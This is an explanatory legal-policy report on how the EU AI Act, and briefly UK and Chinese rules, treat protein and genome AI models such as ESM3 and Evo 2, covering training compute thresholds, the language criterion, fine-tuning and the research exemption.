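# How EU, UK and Chinese rules treat protein and genome AI models

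## What protein and genome models are, and which facts decide how the law treats them

Protein and genome models are biological AI models, meaning models trained mainly on biological data instead of text to predict or design biological molecules. The training data include the amino acid sequences of proteins, the three-dimensional shapes into which those sequences fold, and the DNA that encodes the proteins. Scientists use the models to predict how a protein folds, estimate whether a mutation causes disease, and design molecules that do not occur in nature.

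Most rules for advanced AI were developed with chatbots in mind. The European Union's AI Act, a 2024 regulation, puts duties on the providers of general-purpose AI models, which show significant generality and do a wide range of distinct tasks competently. The United Kingdom relies on voluntary cooperation with its AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models but has no statutory power to compel developers. China requires companies to register certain algorithms with the internet regulator when they offer them to the public, which is known as algorithm filing. The AI Act has no separate class for biological models, so whether and how it applies to one depends on how much computation went into the model, what the model produces, who supplies it and on what terms.

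### What goes in and what comes out

A chatbot runs on a language model, which predicts the next fragment of a word from the text before it. Genome models work in much the same way on a smaller alphabet. Evo 2, the best known of them, predicts the next letter of a DNA sequence, which *Genomic language models could transform medicine but not yet* compares directly with next-word prediction. Given the opening of a genome, Evo 2 continues it letter by letter. In *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, Brixi, Durrant and colleagues prompted it with portions of human mitochondrial DNA, the small separate genome in the structures that supply the cell's energy, and obtained 250 new sequences of about 16,000 letters each. The model can also score an existing sequence by how probable it is. If changing one letter makes the sequence much less probable, the mutation is more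 likely to be harmful. Evo 2 can provide this signal without special training on diseases.

ESM3 is a protein model that fills in missing parts of a protein's description. Its developers described billions of proteins by sequence, structure and function, hid a random part of each description and trained the model to assign a high probability to the hidden pieces. A user supplies whatever is known about the wanted protein and leaves the rest blank. Biohub's *ESM3* describes a demonstration in which researchers gave the model the structure of a few positions at the core of a natural green fluorescent protein, the molecule that makes some jellyfish glow. They made 96 of the model's proposals in the laboratory and found a dim one unlike any known protein. They then made 96 more proposals starting from that protein, and several glowed about as brightly as natural versions. The brightest matches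 its nearest known relative at only 58% of positions.

Neither model can hold a conversation. ESM3 handles human language only as function keywords, which are labels drawn from protein databases and attached to positions in a protein. A user can include these keywords in a prompt, and the model can also predict them for a given protein. This matters in the EU because official guidance ties general-purpose status to the ability to generate language.

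The fear of misuse comes from the models' ability to design. Hopkins (2025), in *Biological AI Is Slipping Through Europe's AI Law*, argues that chatbots could help more people attempt a biological attack by supplying know-how, while biological models could make an attack worse, for example by predicting changes that let a virus spread more easily. Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026), in *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*, split the path to an attack into seven steps and judged that ESM3 could plausibly ease four of them. They call that judgement subjective and cite other researchers who think today's tools add little real-world risk. Some developers have still taken precautions. The training data for the open ESM3 excludes viruses, and Evo 2's excludes viruses that infect animals, plants and other eukaryotes.

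### Training compute

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers in a computer's decimal-like format. People write the totals as powers of ten. 10²³ is a 1 followed by 23 zeros, and raising the exponent by one means ten times as many operations.

As a rule of thumb, training a transformer, a common type of network, takes six operations per parameter per token. Parameters are the model's adjustable numbers, and tokens are the units of training data, such as single amino acids. Two of the six operations run the data forward through the network, and four work backwards to adjust the parameters. The largest ESM3 has 98.5 billion parameters and processed about 1.8 trillion tokens, which comes to 1.06 × 10²⁴ FLOP, close to the 1.07 × 10²⁴ its developers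 report.

Regulators like to measure training compute because a developer can work it out before anyone tests what the model can do. The European Commission's non-binding guidelines of July 2025 use 10²³ floating-point operations as part of their test for general-purpose models, and the AI Act presumes that models trained with more than 10²⁵ have high-impact capabilities.

### Open weights, online access and access on request

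A trained model is essentially a file of parameters, also called weights. A developer who releases open weights lets anyone download the file, run the model on their own machines and retrain it on new data. The developer cannot recall downloaded copies.

When a model is available through an online interface, the weights stay on the developer's servers. Users send queries and get outputs, and the developer can screen requests, keep records or close accounts. With access on request, the developer approves applicants before giving them the weights or switching off some of the filters for them.

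One organisation can offer access to its models in several ways. Biohub's *A world model of protein biology* covers a family of protein models with downloadable weights and a free online platform. The platform's filters restrict sequences and keywords linked to controlled pathogens and toxins, and researchers whose work runs into them can apply for elevated access. The filters don't apply to anyone who runs the downloaded model on their own hardware.

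A model's licence is separate from its form of release. The MIT licence, common in software, permits almost any use, including commercial use, while a non-commercial licence lets people download a model but not make money with it. Open release is the norm in this field. *Biological Foundation Models*, an online index with best-effort access tags, lists 323 models and resources, of which 228 have both open code and open weights and only five are restricted to a website or programming interface.

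### Five examples

EvolutionaryScale, a start-up founded by former Meta researchers, built **ESM3** in three sizes, with roughly 1.4, 7 and 98 billion parameters. Only a 1.4-billion-parameter version has open weights; users reach the others through an online interface. Fortune (2024) reported that the company had raised a $142 million seed round and planned to offer open versions free to academics alongside a commercial one.

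The published accounts disagree about how much compute the open version took. Qureshi and colleagues give 1.07 × 10²⁴ FLOP for the smallest ESM3, which would put it ten times over the 10²³ line. Hopkins attaches about 10²⁴ to the largest. Hopkins is right. Hayes, Rao and colleagues (2024), in *Simulating 500 million years of evolution with a language model*, the preprint that introduced ESM3, report 1.07 × 10²⁴ for the model "at its largest scale". The supplement that Hayes and colleagues (2025) published with the *Science* version of the same paper breaks the figure down by size:

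| ESM3 version | Tokens processed in training | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion parameters, short run | about 80 billion | 6.72 × 10²⁰ |
| 1.4 billion parameters, long run | about 320 billion | 2.7 × 10²¹ |
| 7.7 billion parameters | about 550 billion | 2.47 × 10²² |
| 98.5 billion parameters | about 1.8 trillion | 1.07 × 10²⁴ |

The open version had the long run of 200,000 training steps, so its compute figure is 2.7 × 10²¹. That is about a fortieth of 10²³ and a four-hundredth of what the largest model used. Even the middle size reaches only a quarter of 10²³. The error matters because Qureshi and colleagues chose the open version as their test case, reasoning that a bad actor could most easily copy it. They conclude that the AI Act does not meaningfully regulate it, and the corrected number strengthens that conclusion because the model fails the compute criterion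 as well as the language one.

The provider has changed too. In November 2025 the EvolutionaryScale team joined Biohub, a non-profit medical research organisation founded by Mark Zuckerberg and Priscilla Chan (Gunderson Dettmer, *Gunderson Client EvolutionaryScale Team Joins Biohub in Strategic Transaction*, 2025). Biohub now hosts the code, the weights and the online interface. The AI Act defines a provider as the person or body that develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the market under its own name. Biohub is the obvious candidate today, although it was not ESM3's developer when the model first came out. The open version's licence has also loosened. An early copy of its *esm3-sm-open-v1* page shows a custom non-commercial licence, whereas Biohub's *Model Card for esm3-sm-open-v1* shows the MIT licence.

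Biohub, a non-profit, has since gone further than EvolutionaryScale did. In May 2026 it released ESMC, a newer family of three protein language models. According to Biohub's *ESMC 6B* (2026), the largest took 2.37 × 10²³ FLOP to train and its weights are public, so anyone can now download a protein model above 10²³ FLOP.

**Evo 2** comes from the Arc Institute, a research non-profit in Palo Alto, working with the chip company NVIDIA and scientists at several universities. The smaller version has 7 billion parameters and was trained on 2.4 trillion tokens, and the larger has 40 billion and was trained on 9.3 trillion. The six-operations rule gives almost exactly 10²³ FLOP for the smaller and about 2.2 × 10²⁴ for the larger. These are rough estimates because Evo 2 is not a pure transformer, and the smaller model could fall on either side of the line. Brixi and colleagues released the weights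 of both, the training code and the data under an open-source licence. The Arc Institute's progress note *Evo 2*, published in March 2026, reports more than 100,000 downloads from Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models. It also describes a laboratory test of complete virus genomes designed with a further-trained version of the model, in which 16 of the 285 designs worked. The viruses infect only bacteria.

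**AlphaFold 3**, from Google DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs, takes a list of molecules, such as two proteins and a drug, and predicts the positions of their atoms when they bind. It is what Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, calls a specialised model, as opposed to a protein language model like ESM3. The top language models use about ten times more training compute than the top specialised ones. ESM3 used 10²⁴ operations, so the largest specialised models would have used roughly 10²³. This estimate is too rough to show whether AlphaFold 3 is above or below 10²³. DeepMind offers a free website for non-commercial use. Since November 2024 it has also published the code under a non-commercial licence, and it gives the weights to academic researchers who apply. Hopkins lists AlphaFold among models released as open source, which describes the earlier AlphaFold 2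 better.

**xTrimoPGLM** is a protein language model with 100 billion parameters, built by the Beijing company BioMap and Tsinghua University. Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives* puts its training compute at 6 × 10²³ operations and compares that with a reporting threshold in a 2023 US executive order, which President Trump has since revoked. BioMap has posted weights from the xTrimoPGLM family on Hugging Face, so users in Europe can download a model built in China.

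**RFdiffusion** is an example of the many small tools that come out of university laboratories. David Baker's group at the University of Washington published it in 2023, with open weights and a permissive licence. A user can specify, for example, a site on a virus or tumour cell that the new protein should bind, and the program turns random noise step by step into a protein backbone that fits. Its compute is far below 10²³ FLOP, but its results show that compute is only loosely related to ability. Hayes and colleagues tested models on designing proteins that hold a given small molecule in place. RFdiffusion solved 48% of the tasks within 128 attempts. The largest ESM3 model solved 66% after extra tuning, but the tuned middle-sized model solved only 37%, or 42% with an added intermediate step, despite its 2.47 × 10²² FLOP.

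| Model | Developer | Training compute (FLOP) | Release |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESM3, open version | EvolutionaryScale (start-up), now at Biohub (non-profit) | 2.7 × 10²¹ | Open weights, MIT licence |
| ESM3, largest | Same | 1.07 × 10²⁴ | Online interface |
| Evo 2, 40 billion parameters | Arc Institute (non-profit), NVIDIA, universities | About 2 × 10²⁴, estimated | Open weights, code and data |
| AlphaFold 3 | Google DeepMind, Isomorphic Labs (companies) | Probably around 10²³ or less | Website; weights on request, non-commercial |
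| xTrimoPGLM | BioMap (company), Tsinghua University | About 6 × 10²³ | Weights from the family on Hugging Face |
| RFdiffusion | University of Washington | Far below 10²³ | Open weights, permissive licence |

### The facts that legal treatment turns on

Compute is the easiest fact to establish, yet people still get it wrong, by a factor of 400 in the ESM3 mix-up. The figure has to be for the particular version on offer, since models on both sides of a threshold can share a name. The next fact is the kind of output. Evo 2 produces strings of DNA letters and AlphaFold 3 produces coordinates, and whether either counts as language is a question of interpretation.

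The range of tasks these models can perform is harder to judge. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* puts ESM3 and Evo 2 in the same general-purpose category as large chatbot models. That category makes up about 13% of its database and has no legal force. Evo 2 can score mutations, find genes and write genomes, which is a wide range within biology but a narrow one compared with a chatbot that can draft contracts and debug software.

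A model's legal treatment also depends on who provides it, which can change during the model's life, and on the purpose for which the provider developed it. The AI Act excludes models developed and put into service solely for scientific research. This exclusion is hard to apply to ESM3, which began in a company with commercial plans and is now with a charity, under a licence that lets any drug company build a product on the open version. It is also hard to apply to a university tool such as RFdiffusion, because its makers may have had only research in mind while its licence allows much more.

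The form of release affects both which duties apply and what a provider can do to meet them. Google DeepMind can refuse an applicant for AlphaFold 3's weights, but the Arc Institute cannot retrieve Evo 2 from the people who have it. The last deciding fact is where the model is supplied. EU duties attach to placing a model on the market, which means first supplying it in the EU in the course of a commercial activity, whether paid or free. The developer's home country does not decide whether those duties apply. None of the five examples comes from an EU developer, but Hopkins describes the largest ESM3 as available on the EU market, and a researcher in Paris can download the open models as easily as one in the US or China.

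## Does the model count as general-purpose under the EU AI Act?

The AI Act's duties for models apply only to providers of general-purpose AI models, so a provider must first settle whether its model is general-purpose. Providers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation, inform the companies that build on their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Only providers of models in a stricter class, general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, must also test for dangerous abilities and reduce the danger. Hopkins points out that a model cannot enter that class unless it is general-purpose. If a protein model is not general-purpose, its provider has no duties under this part of the Act, however capable the model is.

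The relevant texts differ in legal weight. Article 3(63) is binding. The recitals, numbered explanations that precede the articles, help courts interpret the Act but create no duties of their own. The Commission guidelines explain how the European Commission, which enforces these rules through its AI Office, interprets them.

### The definition and the recitals

Article 3(63) defines a general-purpose model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be integrated into a variety of downstream systems or applications. The definition applies whether the model is released as a download or through an online interface. It excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market. This exclusion is separate from the research exemption.

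Protein models easily meet the condition about downstream systems. Biohub reports that BioNTech and InstaDeep adapted one of ESM3's predecessors to flag dangerous COVID variants, and that other teams used these earlier models to improve antibodies or predict what enzymes do. The conditions about generality and tasks are much harder to apply because lawmakers did not define "significant generality" or say how many tasks make a "wide range" or how different the tasks have to be.

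Recital 97 does little to clarify the definition. According to the recital, as quoted in a European Commission (2025) consultation paper, the definition should be based on a model's "key functional characteristics", but the characteristics it names, generality and the wide range of tasks, are already in the definition.

Recital 98 is the most favourable text for including biological models. Under it, models with at least a billion parameters that were trained on a large amount of data "using self-supervision at scale" should count as general and as competent at a wide range of tasks. In self-supervision, a model learns by predicting hidden parts of its training data, so nobody has to label the examples. ESM3 was trained this way. Its largest version learned from 2.78 billion natural proteins, according to Hayes and colleagues, and even the open version has 1.4 billion parameters. Read alone,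 recital 98 would make every version of ESM3 a general-purpose AI model, along with both sizes of Evo 2 and the 100-billion-parameter xTrimoPGLM.

But a recital cannot widen the definition in an article, and a model with a billion parameters can still do only one task. Lawmakers also wrote that the number of parameters could, "inter alia", determine generality, so they saw size as one sign among several.

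Recital 99 favours a narrower reading. It gives large generative models as the typical example of a general-purpose model, because they allow flexible generation of content "such as in the form of text, audio, images or video". Qureshi and colleagues infer that lawmakers had in mind the very broad range of abilities that comes with human language. That is a fair guess about intent, but the wording is looser, because "typical" and "such as" introduce illustrations and the list includes images, which, like proteins, are not human language.

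### The Commission's test

Developers cannot easily check their own models against the Act's definition of general-purpose. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) therefore use two facts that a developer already knows, the model's training compute and its type of output. The Commission considered a list of qualifying tasks infeasible. Under the indicative criterion in paragraph 17, a model is general-purpose if its training compute is greater than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language (as text or audio) or turn text into images or video.

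The compute figure is a proxy for the two criteria in recital 98, parameter count and amount of training data, because training compute usually rises in proportion to the number of parameters multiplied by the number of training examples. The Commission considers 10²³ FLOP typical for a billion-parameter model trained on a large amount of data. It bases this on eight unnamed models with 600 million to 3.8 billion parameters and estimated training compute of 7.5 × 10²² to 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP.

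The Commission first proposed a compute threshold of 10²² FLOP and raised it to 10²³ after a public consultation, as the law firm Slaughter and May noted in *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*. It made the change because the draft's reference list included several models below 10²³ that academic groups and research non-profits had trained purely for research, and it decided that these did not represent the models the Act should cover. The middle-sized ESM3, at 2.47 × 10²² FLOP, is above the proposed threshold but below the final one.

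Paragraph 19 explains why the Commission chose language. Models can use language to "communicate, store knowledge, and reason", and in the Commission's view no other kind of output gives them such a wide range of abilities. Image and video generators usually have a narrower range, but the Commission accepts them because they produce many kinds of images and so serve many distinct tasks.

Paragraph 20 then allows exceptions in both directions. A model that meets paragraph 17 is not general-purpose if, exceptionally, it lacks significant generality or cannot do a wide range of distinct tasks. A model that misses paragraph 17 is general-purpose if, exceptionally, it is that general and that versatile anyway. The Commission works through a series of examples:

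| Example model | Training compute (FLOP) | Meets paragraph 17? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model trained on a broad range of text | 10²⁴ | Yes | Likely general-purpose |
| Language model unable to do a wide range of tasks | 10²² | No, too little compute | Out |
| Speech transcription, or speech from text | 10²⁴ | Yes | Out if its tasks are narrow |
| Sharpening or repairing images | 10²⁴ | Yes | Out if its tasks are narrow |
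| Music or sound effects | 10²⁴ | Yes | Out if its tasks are narrow |
| Chess or video games | 10²⁴ | No, wrong kind of output | Out, and narrow tasks confirm it |
| Weather or physical systems | 10²⁴ | No, wrong kind of output | Out, and narrow tasks confirm it |

The examples include no biological models, and no model that fails the criterion in paragraph 17 but still counts as general-purpose because it is unusually general. A protein model would have to qualify that way.

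### Compute settles little for the largest ESM3

The largest ESM3 model took 1.07 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, 10.7 times the threshold, so it meets the compute half of paragraph 17. The Commission lets providers estimate their compute to within 30%, but even an error of that size would leave the model at about 7.5 × 10²³ FLOP, well above the threshold.

The margin matters more for the smaller Evo 2, which comes to almost exactly 10²³ FLOP under the six-operations rule. Since Evo 2 is not a pure transformer, the Arc Institute could instead use the Commission's other method, which multiplies the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the share of that peak they achieved. For example, one of the eight reference models took 200,000 chip-hours, or 720 million chip-seconds, at a peak of 3 × 10¹⁴ operations per second and an assumed 50% utilisation, which gives about 10²³ FLOP.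 With a 30% tolerance, the Arc Institute could in good faith report a figure above or below 10²³.

The outcome for the largest ESM3 model therefore depends on whether it generates language and, if not, whether it is general enough for the exception in paragraph 20.

### Is a protein sequence a language?

Hopkins argues that ESM3 already meets paragraph 17 in full because it reads and writes sequences of amino acids whose combinations carry meaning, much as combinations of words do in English. She makes the same argument for DNA, and notes that NVIDIA has described Evo 2 as using the "language of life". The Commission wrote "language" in paragraph 17 without specifying "human" or "natural". Its example of a covered model does mention "natural language", but Hopkins treats that as one illustration in an open-ended list. The developers' wording also supports her argument, since Hayes and colleagues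 call ESM3 a generative language model and write of a "fundamental language of protein biology".

Qureshi and colleagues draw the opposite conclusion from the same paragraphs. The Commission chose language because models use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason, and they take this to mean communicating with people and storing knowledge in a form people can use. The reference to speech also supports this reading, since people don't speak in protein sequences.

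Their reading fits the text better, and two details of the guidelines support it. First, the Commission added a footnote to paragraph 17 explaining that "text" includes computer code. It was considering which strings of symbols count, but it did not add biological sequences, although protein and DNA models were already well known. Second, the Commission uses a chess-playing model as an example of one that would normally lack the right kind of output, even though a chess program can print a game in standard notation, as letters and numbers, as readily as ESM3 prints a protein. A rule-governed string of symbols therefore does not seem to be enough. When biologists call ESM3 a language model, they are describing how it learned, by predicting hidden tokens.

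Qureshi and colleagues write that ESM3 receives no human-language input at any stage, which is slightly overstated because the model does handle function keywords. ESM3 cannot combine these keywords into a sentence, but a lawyer might still use them to argue that it generates language. The Commission sets a low bar for this in its sound-effects example, where it accepts that a model "can generate language" even when its speech loses consistency over a brief conversation.

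Meeting that test would not settle much, because the sound-effects model is still excluded if its tasks are narrow. Similarly, if Hopkins's argument succeeded, treating protein sequences as language would create an indication that ESM3 is general-purpose, but Biohub, as its provider, could answer under paragraph 20 that the model only does protein work. The practical effect would be that the provider has to explain why its model is an exception, whereas today a regulator would have to explain why it should be included.

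### Is protein work a wide enough range of tasks?

Hopkins's second argument applies even if "language" means human language. She relies on paragraph 20 to argue that ESM3 has the abilities the Commission associates with generality, because it communicates in protein sequences, stores a vast amount of biological knowledge, and reasons across sequence, structure and function.

There is good evidence that ESM3 performs several different tasks competently. It generates new sequences, predicts structures, labels the functions of proteins and performs inverse folding (finding a sequence that will fold into a given shape). On a standard test of structure prediction, where 1 is a perfect match, Hayes and colleagues report a score of 0.895 for the largest ESM3 against 0.865 for ESMFold, a specialised structure predictor. They also gave ESM3 the active site of trypsin, a digestive enzyme, and asked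 for a protein of 150 amino acids instead of the natural 223. According to computer predictions, the design kept the site's geometry and the overall fold. The glowing protein that the team made in the laboratory is further evidence of the model's competence.

The main disagreement is over whether tasks within one field can add up to a wide range. Qureshi and colleagues observe that the Act leaves this open. Article 3(63) does not require the tasks to come from different subjects. Predicting a structure and writing a sequence have different inputs, outputs and measures of success, which is a natural meaning of "distinct". However, all of ESM3's tasks are about proteins, a much narrower range than that of a chatbot that can draft a contract, explain a diagnosis and write software.

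Qureshi and colleagues think the Commission's example of a model for "physical systems" closely matches ESM3. The example is weaker evidence than they suggest, because the Commission limited it to models that can competently perform only a narrow set of tasks, and whether ESM3's tasks are narrow is the point in dispute. The example fits AlphaFold 3 much better, since predicting where atoms sit is essentially all it does.

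Image generators are the most useful comparison for Hopkins's argument. The Commission is willing to call text-to-image models general-purpose, even though they only make pictures, because pictures have so many uses. Proteins also have many uses, from medicines and laboratory markers to enzymes that break down plastic. Qureshi and colleagues reply that image generators still take instructions in human language. Paragraph 17 does require text as the input, but the Commission's reason, given in paragraph 19, is the variety of outputs. That reasoning could extend to protein models fairly easily.

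Hopkins takes the comparison too far when she applies it to narrow models. She argues that a narrow biological model may qualify because other tools can use its output, for example when one model writes a viral genome and another predicts how virulent the virus would be. The danger is real, but her argument does not fit the definition, because Article 3(63) treats use in downstream systems as a separate condition, in addition to generality. If being useful to other programs were enough to make a model general, that condition would be redundant, and nearly every design tool, including RFdiffusion, could arguably count as general-purpose.

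The word "exceptionally" also poses a difficulty for the argument from generality. Paragraph 20 suits occasional odd cases, but Hopkins wants the AI Office to use it for a whole family of models. She would probably agree that this is awkward, since she asks for published criteria on biological generality so that the Office doesn't have to decide model by model.

Under the current guidelines, the largest ESM3 model is not general-purpose unless someone makes the case for an exception. The question is closer under the Act itself, because recital 98 describes ESM3 almost exactly. The Commission states in paragraph 9 of the guidelines that only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act with authority, and that each case needs its own assessment. It also states that it will base its enforcement on its own reading. A provider can therefore use the guidelines to predict what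 the AI Office will do, but the Court could decide differently, and if it gave more weight to recital 98 it could include models that the Commission now leaves out.

### When fine-tuning makes a laboratory a provider

Few laboratories train a large protein model from scratch, and many fine-tune an existing one, which means training it further on a smaller dataset, such as data on one family of enzymes. Recital 97 states that general-purpose AI models may be modified into new models, but the Act does not specify when someone who modifies a model becomes a provider.

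The Commission treats someone who modifies another provider's general-purpose AI model as a provider only if the change makes a significant difference to the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative threshold is a modification that uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. The threshold is relative because training a larger model on the same data takes more compute, so a fixed number would treat large and small models unequally. A laboratory that becomes a provider this way has duties only for its own modification, so it documents what it changed and summarises the data it added.

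A third of the 1.07 × 10²⁴ FLOP used to train the largest ESM3 is about 3.6 × 10²³ FLOP. That is more than three times the threshold for a general-purpose model, and hardly any laboratory could afford it. Laboratories also can't download the largest version. If a laboratory fine-tuned it through the developer's online interface, the developer would still control the weights, which the Commission thinks may matter in deciding who made the modification.

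A laboratory is much more likely to use the open version of ESM3, which took 2.7 × 10²¹ FLOP to train. The one-third rule does not apply to modifications of this version, because it presupposes that the original is a general-purpose AI model, and the open ESM3 meets neither the compute nor the language criterion. Even if the rule did apply, a group that fine-tuned the model on 100,000 enzymes averaging 300 amino acids each, with ten passes through the data, would not become a provider. The threshold would be 9 × 10²⁰ FLOP, equivalent to training on about 107 billion tokens. The group would train on 300 million tokens, or 2.5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP under the six-operations rule, which is roughly 360 times below the threshold.

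Using the largest model's training compute instead of the open version's would set the threshold about 400 times too high. If the original model's training compute is unknown and cannot be estimated, the Commission's fallback is a third of 10²³ FLOP, or 3.3 × 10²² FLOP. That is about 12 times the compute used to train the open ESM3 from scratch, which makes it far too high for a model of this size. A laboratory could not properly use the fallback, though, because the developers have published the compute figure.

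The Commission's indicative threshold, a third of the original model's training compute, is a poor guide to how much a modification changes a biological model's abilities. BioNTech and InstaDeep built their COVID warning tool by fine-tuning an ESM model on spike proteins, which the virus uses to enter cells, and flagged all 16 variants of concern before the World Health Organization designated them. Someone could likewise fine-tune an open model on the viral proteins that its developers left out of the training data, using far less than a third of the original compute. The Commission's underlying principle, a significant change in capabilities, could cover this case even though it falls below the threshold. The Commission admits that few modifications currently meet the threshold and calls it primarily forward-looking.

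### Proposals to widen the language criterion

Hopkins wants the AI Office to publish guidance on biological models, either confirming that protein and DNA sequences count as language or setting criteria for generality within biology. She prefers general guidance to case-by-case rulings, which could treat similar models differently and would miss any model that nobody brought to the Office's attention. The law firm CMS relayed her warning to legal readers in *Could biological AI slip through the regulatory gap?* (December 2025).

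Qureshi and colleagues suggest that the Commission delete the language requirement from its guidelines, write an exemption from it, or add a test for models that do a wide range of tasks within one specialised domain. Because the guidelines are non-binding, the Commission could make any of these changes alone. The paper also proposes amending the Act so that a model could count as a systemic risk without first being general-purpose. This would be more robust but would need the full legislative process.

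Hopkins expects the objection that wider rules would hold back useful research. She answers that only the most powerful models would face the strictest duties, and that the research exemption would protect academic work. The first point is sound, since the ordinary duties are mostly paperwork. A provider that releases its weights under a free and open-source licence can also skip the technical documentation and the appointment of an EU representative, which leaves only the copyright policy and the summary of training data. The Arc Institute could probably meet those two duties for Evo 2. The second point depends on whether the research exemption covers a model that anyone may use commercially, which is doubtful.

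A more technical objection is that if the Commission simply deleted the language requirement, a weather model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP would meet the criterion, and its provider would have to show that it is narrow. A test for generality within a domain would avoid this, but someone would have to decide what a domain is and how many tasks within it are enough. Such a test would not meet the Commission's aim of having conditions that are "simple to check".

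A wider criterion would also miss some of the risky models. It would cover the largest ESM3, the larger Evo 2 and Biohub's ESMC 6B, but not the open ESM3 or RFdiffusion, which used far too little compute. Lowering the threshold to include them would undo the Commission's decision to keep non-commercial research models out of the reference group. The models it did cover would at first have documentation and copyright duties, but no obligation to test for dangerous abilities. The change is worth making mainly because the Commission can designate a model as a systemic risk only if the model is already general-purpose.

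The European Commission has adopted none of these proposals. As of December 2026, its July 2025 guidelines are unchanged, with no clarification on biological models. Its *AI Act* page still presents them as the guidance on scope. The page also lists the changes made by the AI Omnibus, a package of amendments in force since 27 July 2026. None of the listed changes concerns the definition of a general-purpose AI model.

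The Commission has promised to review the guidelines when experience or technology makes that necessary, and it may in future use benchmarks (standard tests of ability) alongside compute. Its in-house science service, the Joint Research Centre (2025), has since released six outside studies on how to identify and classify general-purpose models. In the centre's report *Artificial Intelligence for Biology*, Ruiz Serra, Fortuna and colleagues (2026) analysed 480 biological AI systems and described their work as relevant to implementing the AI Act. They found that frameworks for assessing the misuse potential of such models are still under development, which may help explain why the Commission has not written a biological criterion. Their report does not necessarily represent the Commission's position.

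Providers have to classify their own models, and mistakes have become more expensive since the Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. The Commission can now impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Three weeks later, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to providers of general-purpose models. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the Office expects providers to have already checked the criteria themselves. ESM3 came out before August 2025, so if it counts as general-purpose, its provider has until 2 August 2027 to comply. Providers get no such grace period for new models placed on the market today.

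## Does the EU research exemption apply?

A general-purpose model can still fall outside the AI Act if its developers made it only for science. Universities, research non-profits and company research teams build many of the protein and genome models in use, but it is unclear how many of these are exempt, because biologists usually publish their models and lawyers disagree about whether the exemption still applies after publication.

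### Three provisions that people confuse

The Act has two exclusions for research and a separate rule that reduces the duties of open-source providers. The three provisions differ in what they exempt and where the exemption ends.

| Provision | What it takes out of the Act | Operative words | When it stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 2(6), the research exemption | The model itself and its output | "developed and put into service for the sole purpose of scientific research and development" | When the model has any other purpose |
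| Article 2(8) | Research, testing and development work on any model, including a commercial one | "prior to their being placed on the market or put into service" | On release, or when testing moves into real-world conditions |
| Article 53(2) | Two of the documentation duties for general-purpose models | A free and open-source licence allowing "access, usage, modification, and distribution" | When the model counts as a systemic risk |

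The July 2026 amendments did not change the 2024 wording of Article 2(6), as shown in the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the amended Act, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

Article 2(8) has no purpose test. A drug company that plans from the start to sell a protein model can train it and test it in the laboratory without any duties under the Act until it releases the model. Bizzaro and Napolitano (2025), in *Balancing Innovation and Regulation* (*BioLaw Journal*), describe Article 2(8) as covering models developed solely for research, but the word "sole" appears only in the other research exclusion, Article 2(6). Article 2(6) is therefore harder to satisfy, but it can still cover a finished model that scientists already use.

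Article 2(8) does not cover testing in real-world conditions, which the Act defines as temporary testing of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulated environment. Making the proteins that ESM3 proposed and measuring how brightly they glow is laboratory work. Using a genome model to score patients' mutations is closer to real-world testing. Meszaros, Huys and Ioannidis (2026), in *Challenges in applying the EU AI act research exemptions*, consider a diagnostic system that runs in a hospital and sends data back to its developers but shows doctors nothing. They conclude that this may already be real-world testing, because the developers are testing the system for its intended purpose.

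Article 53(2), by contrast, applies only to models that are already within the Act. A provider that publishes the weights, along with information on the model's architecture and use, can skip the technical documentation and the information for companies that build on the model, but must still complete the rest of the paperwork. Publishing the weights therefore cannot by itself take a model out of the Act, because this partial relief would then have no purpose.

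Wernick and Meding (2025), in *EU AI Act's Research Exemptions Can Break the Publication Norms*, suspect that Articles 2(6) and 2(8) do not cover general-purpose models, because they refer to "AI models" without naming general-purpose ones. General-purpose models would then have only their own research rules. These include the clause in Article 3(63) on models used for research before they reach the market, and recital 109, under which people who develop or use models for scientific research need not comply with the general-purpose duties. The doubt is probably unfounded, since the ordinary meaning of "AI models" includes general-purpose ones. Recital 109 is still useful to academics because, unlike Article 2(6), it does not require research to be the only purpose, but a recital cannot create an exemption that the articles lack.

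### What "sole purpose" requires

Article 2(6) exempts a model only if its developers made it solely for scientific research and whoever puts it to use does so solely for scientific research. Meszaros and colleagues give medical examples. A university that builds a system to analyse cancer images and uses it only in the laboratory is exempt, but a hospital research unit that builds a lung cancer tool and then uses it in routine care is not. A university that buys a company's lung cancer tool and uses it purely for research is not exempt either, because the company did not develop it solely for research.

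Recital 25 supports that last result. Its text, as reproduced in the AI Act Explorer, an online copy of the law, affirms respect for the freedom of science. But apart from systems made and used solely for research, "any other AI system that may be used" for research remains subject to the Act. A commercial tool therefore does not become exempt when scientists use it for research.

EFPIA, the trade association of Europe's research-based drug companies, reads the law more generously and maintains that AI tools used solely for medicines research and development are exempt. EFPIA considers how a company uses the tool but not why someone built it. It also assumes that finding a new medicine counts as scientific research, a term the Act does not define. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) points out that recital 25 treats "product-oriented research" separately. A company that runs a protein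 model to find a drug it can sell is at least partly doing product-oriented research.

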